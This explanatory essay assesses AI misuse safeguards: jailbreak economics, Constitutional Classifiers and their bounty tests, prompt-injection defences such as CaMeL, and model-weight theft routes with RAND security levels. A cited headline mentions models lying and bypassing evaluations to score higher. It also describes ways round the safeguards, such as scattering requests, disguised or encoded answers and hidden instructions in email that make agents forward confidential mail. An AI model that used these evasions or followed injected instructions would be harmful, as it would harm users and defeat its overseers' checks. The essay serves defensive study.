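The new filter stops the amateur. The criminal group's profit falls from $59,500 to $10,000, and the group now needs at least 17 victims to cover its costs. If the company repairs the weakness after ten victims, the group loses $20,000. The filter has little effect on the state, whose total cost rises by about a tenth. The jailbreak would have to cost more than $4.5 million, or 9,000 times the original price, before the state's operation lost money on paper.

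The formula assumes that attackers weigh gains against costs and can raise the money. Somebody who wants to kill thousands of people may put no limit on V, so to them any attack is worth its cost. A lack of money or skill can still stop them, since an amateur with $1,000 cannot carry out a $50,000 attack. AI companies have put their strongest filters around biological and chemical weapons, where few attackers seek profit, so there the view depends more on attackers being poor or unskilled than on their being rational.

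### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented defence of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop people without scientific training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs detailed and correct answers to nearly all of a long series of questions, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in five is therefore of little use to them. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can develop once and reuse for a whole project.

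Sharma and colleagues begin with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, with both harmless and harmful answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers train two classifiers on all this material, adding ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers learn what not to block. When a new danger appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

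The input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Because the output classifier receives only the answer, Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block messages that ask for an encoded reply.

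A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. The first test used a prototype with thresholds so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Participants, 183 of whom took an active part, were told how the prototype was designed and were offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

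Participants spent more than 3,000 hours, with a best estimate of 4,720, and sent in 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the most successful participant's reports together answered six questions. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. Many of the successes were probably less useful than they looked, because participants had mostly exploited the automatic grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to collect points.

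An earlier version of the defence refused 44% of requests, too many for any company to sell the chatbot. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic then held a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The filters held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025), a commentary co-written by a founder of the security company Gray Swan, concluded that such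 filters do much to stop casual attackers, but skilled attackers with enough time still get through.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a weapon-maker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly triggered them.

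### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text, and the input classifier would miss it. They could also get the model to answer in disguised terms, which looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question. Such attacks made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% under one of these attacks and 32% under another. An attacker who uses them therefore gets less value for the money, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that weakens the model even less.

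To close these gaps, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that assesses the whole exchange. It reads the question, then checks the answer alongside it in batches as the model writes. Disguised wording is much easier to spot next to the request that set up the disguise. The new classifier worked well without a separate output classifier, but it used 50% more computing than the old pair of input and output classifiers.

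They offset the extra computation by adding a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast filter checks whether a conversation concerns biology before a slower one examines it.

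The final design first screens exchanges using signals from inside the guarded model. As a language model works out what to write next, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and sums the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. They calculate that, on one open-weight model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

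The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Because the probe reads internal signals, the main impossibility theorem of Ball and colleagues does not cover this design.

| | First version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
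| Bounty testing | More than 3,000 hours on the prototype | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts |
| Highest bounty | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None in the prototype, one in the public demonstration | None |
| Refusals | 44% of traffic for the prototype, then 0.38 percentage points above normal | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% for the later version | About 1% |

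The large saving in computing is easy to verify, but the gain in strength is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to a rebuilt version of the older design and one in 198,000 queries to the new design. If the new design were no stronger and successes came at random, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used partly different questions, and the two designs guarded different models.

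The size of the drop in refusals also depends on which figure is used for the older design. The original paper gives 0.38%, but the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of traffic. Refusals can also rise when a company wants more protection. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, so that a request about hacking has to look very clearly safe to get through. False alarms came up in less than 5% of sessions in testing, according to *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5* (2026), and over 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak. People with legitimate questions therefore bear much of the burden of a strong filter.

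### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

For the 2026 version, the phrase means that no bounty hunter got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. One participant still got harmful answers, having found a high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. A universal jailbreak may also exist. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version that came just before the final one.

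These tests involve little work by the standards of organised attackers. One full-time employee could work 1,736 hours in about ten months, and a ten-person criminal team at RAND's OC3 level could do so in about a month. An OC4 operation, with a hundred people working for a year, could put in a hundred times as many hours. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) warns that a time-limited exercise may fairly represent attackers of low or medium sophistication but could severely overstate security against more sophisticated ones.

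Participants in the first test also had little reason to go further once an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, because they could then claim their prize money. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also try to estimate how much partial success would help a weapon-maker. They imagine a project with many consecutive steps, where the attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. If a ten-step project needed detailed answers throughout, the attacker would get all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). They conclude that the filters could reduce a model's usefulness for long projects by several orders of magnitude, though they call the calculation illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, but in practice an attacker can try again after a failure,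 and a jailbreak that works on one question will often work on the next.

Evidence from real misuse is thin. Anthropic described the malicious operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of them used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This would fit with the stricter safeguards on those models deterring attackers, but Fable 5 reached the public only in June, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

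### Which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop

Anthropic's classifiers are part of AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that it introduced in May 2025. Anthropic later described that standard as mainly about chemical and biological weapons from "threat actors with relatively modest resources and expertise". When it switched the protections on, Anthropic explained that they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to keep people from learning single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

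In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need months to make a biological weapon and would ask the model dozens of questions in that time. It considers the most likely danger to be someone finding a strong universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search. It thinks an attacker could plausibly discover one privately, but considers this less likely because even long bounty programmes turn up only a few. Anthropic claims that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights.

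The company makes no such claim about states. Its 2025 measures to protect model weights were meant for "non-state threat actors", and the risk report excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from the threats its security should stop. The report sets a higher standard for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which would probably require a well-funded team of experts. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and security should roughly match RAND's SL4. In February, Anthropic had not extended its strong classifiers to cover these weapons. It argued that the risk was low because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not give such a team much help. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and the report warns that filters broad enough to cover these weapons might also hinder useful biological research.

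Zhang's review of other developers' policies showed that they plan for quite different attackers. A test result applies only to the kind of attacker who took part, and most of the published testing hours so far come from bounty hunters.

### Where the price falls

Attackers can most easily afford a high development cost if they can share it. A universal jailbreak that costs $50,000 to develop would come to $50 each if a thousand people shared the expense. If the jailbreak were sold, amateurs whom the defence would otherwise stop could get past it for a small fee.

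Anthropic replies that wide use exposes a jailbreak. A seller has to find buyers who won't report the jailbreak to the company, though each could collect a bounty for doing so. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and it watches black markets partly to check that criminals are not offering more. It also found that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may block others that nobody has reported. These measures reduce n and should work well against a criminal business that needs many customers, but they do much less against a group that secretly develops a jailbreak for its own use.

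Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks treats this kind of sharing as part of the danger. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. These correspond roughly to V, n, c and D in the formula. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw then. Today it would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

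The formula also uses the cost of the cheapest route, which may not go through the filter. During the first bounty test, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let participants see up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered. Anthropic exempts some customers with legitimate needs from the classifiers, and one life sciences company may use up to 10,000 exemptions. Stealing the login of one of those users might be cheaper than defeating the classifiers, although the company vets and monitors these users.

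The largest known gap was inside Anthropic's own operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the company's August 2026 risk report, which says that for eleven months the classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, often after weak screening by outside vendors. Nobody has reported any misuse. But while the gap was open, anyone with a contractor's job could get past the classifiers without technical skill, however much effort the bounty tests implied this would take.

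States can afford even the expensive route. If the invented figure of $50,000 were accurate, it would be half a per cent of the largest OC4 budget. Anthropic acknowledges that government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have already found universal jailbreaks tailored to its safeguards. The testers also built a program that developed a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. They were working with Anthropic, which used their results to improve its filters, but a hostile agency with the same skills would keep its results secret.

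### Whether layers add up

Defenders hope to make attacks take more effort by combining several safeguards. Engineers call this defence in depth. It is also called the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice rarely lines up with a hole in the next. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, an attack gets past all three 0.1% of the time. If they all miss the same attacks, that rises to 10%, and the second and third filters add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between, and an attacker who knows the design will look for inputs that all the safeguards miss.

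McKenzie and colleagues found that layered safeguards that had stopped standard attacks mostly failed against an attack designed to defeat those safeguards. The researchers had built the system they tested from publicly available models, so the result does not measure the strength of any company's product.

Cunningham and colleagues reply, in effect, that defenders can choose layers with different weaknesses. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier bounty testing, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. One reason may be that the probe reads activations while the classifier reads text, so wording that misleads one need not mislead the other. Anthropic adds that a model's internal signals are much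 harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer.

However, the people who wrote those 7,000 exchanges were not trying to fool a probe and a classifier together. Mistakes that look independent on old attacks may coincide on a new one designed to cause both. Attackers can also defeat defences that rely on internal signals, as Derya and Sunar showed by breaking one. The 1,736 hours of testing on the complete system are better evidence, because those participants had to beat both layers and only one came close. That is a serious obstacle for a lone attacker or a small group. But every layer works by recognising harmful exchanges, so an attacker with enough time can keep searching for one that they all miss.

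## The view that only limits on what a system can do will hold

People who hold this view expect attackers to fool the model sooner or later, so they put the protection in the ordinary software around it, which limits what the system can do. A filter can stop only the attacks it recognises, but even a skilled attacker cannot get a system to send email if it has no means of sending any.

The argument applies mainly to agents that read text written by strangers, where the harm is an action such as sending a file to the wrong person. Some engineers use similar reasoning to propose keeping model weights in isolated data centres. Rescorla says that current best practice for agents is to assume the model will misbehave and try to limit the damage.

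### Why models confuse instructions with data

Web developers have solved a problem that looks much the same. Many early websites inserted visitors' input directly into commands written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL in place of a name could make the database run it and return every record. Developers now prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries. They send the database a command with gaps for the visitor's input, and the database treats whatever fills a gap as a value, even if it looks like a command.

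The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can keep them apart. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Labels placed around the email are part of the same sequence, so training can make a model less likely to obey the text inside them but cannot rule it out. The prompting and training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all depended on the model to keep instructions and data separate.

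David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its special permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but nobody knows how to fix it in a language model. Designers should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. If they cannot accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

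On this view, when a model reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. David C credits this rule to Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company would not let a stranger send mail from a director's account, so a model that has just read a stranger's message should not be able to do so either.

### An email assistant and a hostile message

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email and send the summary to her deputy. One message, sent by an attacker, contains a hidden instruction to find emails about a planned merger and forward them to an outside address.

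An ordinary agent loads the messages into the same conversation where it decides what to do next. If the hidden text works, the agent searches the mailbox, forwards what it finds, and then sends the summary as usual. Every step uses permissions that the manager granted, so the mail server allows it.

A safer assistant chooses its actions before it opens any mail. It commits to reading today's messages, summarising them and sending one email to the deputy, so the hidden text cannot add a search or a second email. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues call this plan-then-execute in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). The hidden text can still change the details of each step, including the content of the summary.

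CaMeL adds further protection. Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, mainly at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models, an idea that Willison had proposed in 2023. The planning model sees the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

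```
messages = read_email(today)
summary = reading_model("Summarise these", messages)
send_email(deputy, summary)
```

The reading model receives the emails but has no tools, so it can only return text. Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before every action.

The records matter when the user's request leaves out a detail that an attacker can supply. If the manager asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in her lawyer's latest email, an attacker who impersonates the lawyer can provide a different address without changing the program. A policy can catch this because the address came from an untrusted message and the address's owner has no permission to read the contract. The assistant then refuses or asks the manager.

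| Design | Can the hostile email get the merger messages forwarded? | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Yes, if it fools the model | Anything the assistant's tools allow |
| Plan-then-execute | No, the plan contains no such step | Falsify the summary, or change a detail that the plan left open |
| Two models, no data policies | No, the planning model never sees the email | Falsify the summary, or supply a false address when the request takes one from an email |
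| CaMeL with data policies | No | Falsify a summary that goes to a permitted recipient |

The last risk is real. A summary telling the deputy that the manager wants an invoice paid today would break no rule, because the manager did ask for a summary to go to the deputy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a tampered draft could hide confidential data in invisible characters.

### Narrower agents

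Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six designs, including plan-then-execute and CaMeL's program-writing. The strictest is the action selector, which turns a customer's request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the last order. It never sees the result, so text there can't influence it, but it is limited to the actions on the list.

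Another design suits jobs that involve many documents. To collect this month's invoices, for example, the system gives each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can at worst get a hostile file included, which they could also do by sending a fake invoice.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a rougher test for designers who do not want to rebuild their agent. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it reads untrustworthy material, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The manager's assistant has all three, so she would have to approve its actions, stop it from reading strangers' mail, or stop it from sending messages. The rule is easy to apply, but an agent with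 only two of the properties can still be unsafe. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files may do serious damage without seeing any private data.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL reduces task completion most with weak models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, using the AgentDojo tasks. The models completed 59.4% of tasks with no defence and 24.9% with CaMeL, while the average run grew from 28,000 tokens to 93,700. Many of the programs the models wrote for CaMeL contained errors, and each attempt to fix them required more model calls. One model failed to produce a working program 68% of the time. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 2,322 to 20 out of 13,935, though partly because some agents did nothing.

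Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents on 112 tasks in industrial asset management. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agents had to plan before seeing any data. If an ordinary agent opens a file and learns that it needs another one, it can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it.

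Those tests ran without CaMeL's data policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, turned them on for AgentDojo's banking tasks. Two models had completed 67% and 71% of these tasks without the policies, and both completed 37.5% with them. Some tasks require what the policies forbid, such as reading a file and making the payment it describes. CaMeL also took significantly longer than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

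How much usefulness is lost depends heavily on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written, so a sufficiently flexible plan would make it only slightly less useful. The loss is greater for agents that investigate problems as they go.

### Low failure rates and guarantees

The best models now resist most prompt injections without any such design, so it is unclear whether the loss is worth accepting. The security company Gray Swan published independent test results in December 2026. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight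 model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* explains that the 15 attacks were all different, so the figures measure resistance to a varied set of attacks rather than one repeated trick.

A failure rate of 2.3% is low for one user but not for an attacker with many targets. If each target falls with probability 0.023, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 falls is

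1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

An attacker needs about 30 targets for an even chance of success. A model ten times as resistant would reduce the chance of success with 100 targets to about 21%, but the attacker could bring it back to 90% by trying 1,000, at little extra cost.

Real attempts are not independent, because many targets use the same model in the same product. Suppose the attacks work 23% of the time on one email product in ten and never on the other nine, so the average is still 2.3%. If an attacker's 100 targets all use the same product, chosen at random, the attacker has only about a 10% chance of compromising any of them, but will compromise about 23 if the product is vulnerable.

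A well-resourced attacker would not choose at random, because it can buy the same product, practise on it in private and send only the message that works. After a red-teaming competition, NIST, the US standards agency, found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too. The connection between targets also helps defenders, since a company that finds the first victim may be able to protect the rest. For an intelligence service interested in a single ministry, the 90% figure matters much less than how far it can improve on 2.3% by studying that ministry's assistant.

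A guarantee holds however many times an attacker tries. If the manager's assistant has no step that forwards mail, no hostile message can make it forward any. Tests alone cannot establish such a guarantee. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with no added defence resisted all 949 attacks, but that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent targets would have a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed.

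### A check in ordinary code

A study of nine set-ups seems to support the view directly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off and put three secrets, including a login token, in its hidden instructions. An AI attacker then revised its requests over as many as 500 rounds of ten attempts. The set-up that screened users' messages had a near-total leak in round 39, and the one with written security rules had one in round 49. Placing security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt worked until round 277, the longest of any single defence that relied on the model. Only the two set-ups with an output filter held, leaking nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks on each. The filter was ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden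 instructions.

However, the filter checked only for exact pieces of the hidden text, and so did the researchers' scoring. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply that encoded the token or spelled it out letter by letter could have passed the filter and counted as no leak. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

Using ordinary code did not guarantee that a defence would hold. The screening of users' messages, which included a fixed list of forbidden patterns, was the first defence to fall. A program can check a reply for three known secrets, but nobody can list every way of asking for them. The weaker defences did far better together than alone. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks extracted only fragments of the instructions and none of the secrets. The most reliable protection they recommend is to keep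 secrets out of the prompt.

### Where the limits give way

Strict enforcement does not help if the permissions are wrong. Progent, the defence that held in Ma and colleagues' automated tests, can have the agent's own model write a list of permitted actions for each request. When Xu and colleagues had their 15 models do this, attacks succeeded against 14 of them, 676 times in all. The lists also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes the agents tried to make under attack, so they were too strict as well as too loose. Larger models did not write safer lists.

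Xu and colleagues responded with CapLite, in which ordinary code, rather than the model, works out from each tool's description which details decide whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. The agent may act only if the user's request states those details, and otherwise it must ask. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. The agents completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. CapLite does not protect the text of a message, as in the example of the false summary.

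Other failures come from the software around the models. CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted a hostile instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents handled the planted text as untrusted data, but the second included it in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any team of CaMeL agents that reads untrusted data has this weakness. Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. On a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never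 with the remedy. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used the same gap, so closing it stopped them all, whereas developers can seldom eliminate a model's occasional failures with a single fix.

Garby and colleagues found leaks in the way CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "poor" if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL treats the marker as secret only if the change takes place. Otherwise the marker still counts as public, although anyone who reads it can learn that the balance is not low. CaMeL also leaks information when it retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough repetitions could reveal all of it.

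Flaws like these are easier to fix than a model's susceptibility to deception, because programmers can reason about code. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on software with machine-checked proofs that it tracks data correctly. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent is allowed to approve such uses of untrusted data when it plans a task. Without that permission, it blocks the attack but can no longer carry out the user's request.

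Many designs leave the hard cases to the user, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will accept unsafe actions, and that even careful ones may miss hidden data. It helps to ask users for approval less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its coding agent, Claude Code, to chosen folders and internet addresses had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. In December 2025, Google announced that the agent in its Chrome browser would be able to use only websites relevant to the task and would ask before making a payment. Such limits let the agent change its plan as it works and reduce the harm a successful injection can do, but they lack CaMeL's guarantee about which actions the agent will take.

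A capable attacker can also attack the parts that these designs trust, such as the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Deep and colleagues mention a flaw, disclosed in March 2026, in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. A malicious webpage could insert instructions into the assistant as soon as someone visited it. If an instruction arrives as though the user had typed it, CaMeL's planning model will write a program to carry it out.

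### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL and most of the other designs assume an honest user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a partial defence for companies that cannot assume this. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system can turn the request into a database search, delete the customer's message, and write the reply from the search results alone. Ordinary access controls also work, since a chatbot that can open only one customer's orders cannot reveal anybody else's.

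Such limits work because the dealer knows which actions its customers are not entitled to take. But people who seek help with a weapon or malware want an answer, and a general-purpose chatbot is built to give answers. To stop them, the provider has to judge which questions and answers are harmful, which again means relying on filters and refusal training. Rescorla concludes that providers cannot practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open models if a company's safeguards get in their way.

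## The view that states will go around the safeguards

A state that wants the capabilities of a leading model can get them without defeating the model's filters. It can steal the weights and run the model on its own computers, recruit an employee, plant material in the training data, or download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. People who hold this view accept that filters and refusal training stop amateurs and many criminals, but they think a company that fears states should put its effort into guarding its data centres, staff and training data.

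Theft is the most serious of these routes because nobody can recall a stolen copy. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Lisa Thiergart (2025) treats losing control over a model as much worse than losing intellectual property. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that plans defences against the most capable states.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 methods of stealing a model's weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

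| Category | Number of ways | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits software flaws, from known ones that the company has not fixed to a stock of secret ones |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks staff out of their logins, cracks passwords, or extends what a stolen account can reach |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks or secretly weakens the system that checks who may enter |
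| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a less secure copy of the weights or a neglected way in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine learning software, or reconstructs or imitates the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches into a network with no outside connection, reads stray electronic signals, or taps a line |
| Physical access | 7 | Plants a device, slips past the guards, breaks in armed, or takes the site by military force |
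| Supply chain | 3 | Tampers with equipment or code that the company buys in, or goes through a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or extorts staff, or gets its own candidate hired |

Strong protection against hacking does not stop an attacker from bribing an engineer. Some of the tools are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods likely to be feasible only for attackers at OC4 or OC5, so a company preparing for criminals could reasonably ignore those eight and be unprepared for a state.

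The experts largely agreed on what weaker attackers can do and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed much more about what states can do, especially about whether states hold large stocks of secret software flaws and how well they can read a computer's stray signals. Few people outside intelligence agencies have seen state operations, so the estimates about states are the least certain in the report.

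### Five levels of protection

Each of RAND's security levels includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
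| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary state operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
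| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the leading states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematically verified hardware, trusted suppliers only, eight independent layers |

The biggest practical change comes between SL2 and SL3. A company at SL2 has sound defences against outsiders but has not planned for a dishonest employee, whom RAND considers one of the main dangers at that level. From SL3 up, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access. At SL4, it can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and its security team needs people with experience of intelligence agencies.

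RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 it said that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

### What the highest level demands

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a first set of requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with help from security staff at several AI companies. They focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it.

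In their design, researchers work on a network cut off from the internet and all other outside systems. The weights sit in enclaves within that network, each inside a single building. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write or try out code there. The buildings have interlocking double doors, almost no windows, no wireless devices and shielding against stray radio signals. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

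Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how fast data can leave. The limit is there in case every other measure fails, and it works because weights are large:

time to remove the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and outgoing data is limited to 10 kilobytes a second. A thief with complete control of the computers inside would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to send out a full copy. But a chatbot that sends 100 bytes of text a second to each of a million users sends out 100 megabytes a second, and a thief who could hide the weights in that traffic would need less than three hours. A strict limit therefore suits a company's internal research much better than a public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some thought extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate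 use, and others thought ineffective and very harmful to it.

This protection would slow developers down. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff carry any transfer above the limit on encrypted drives, and they concede that this may make multi-site training infeasible. Existing chips also lack some of the necessary security features. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attack. Chipmakers need years to add the missing features, so a company has to request them long before it needs them.

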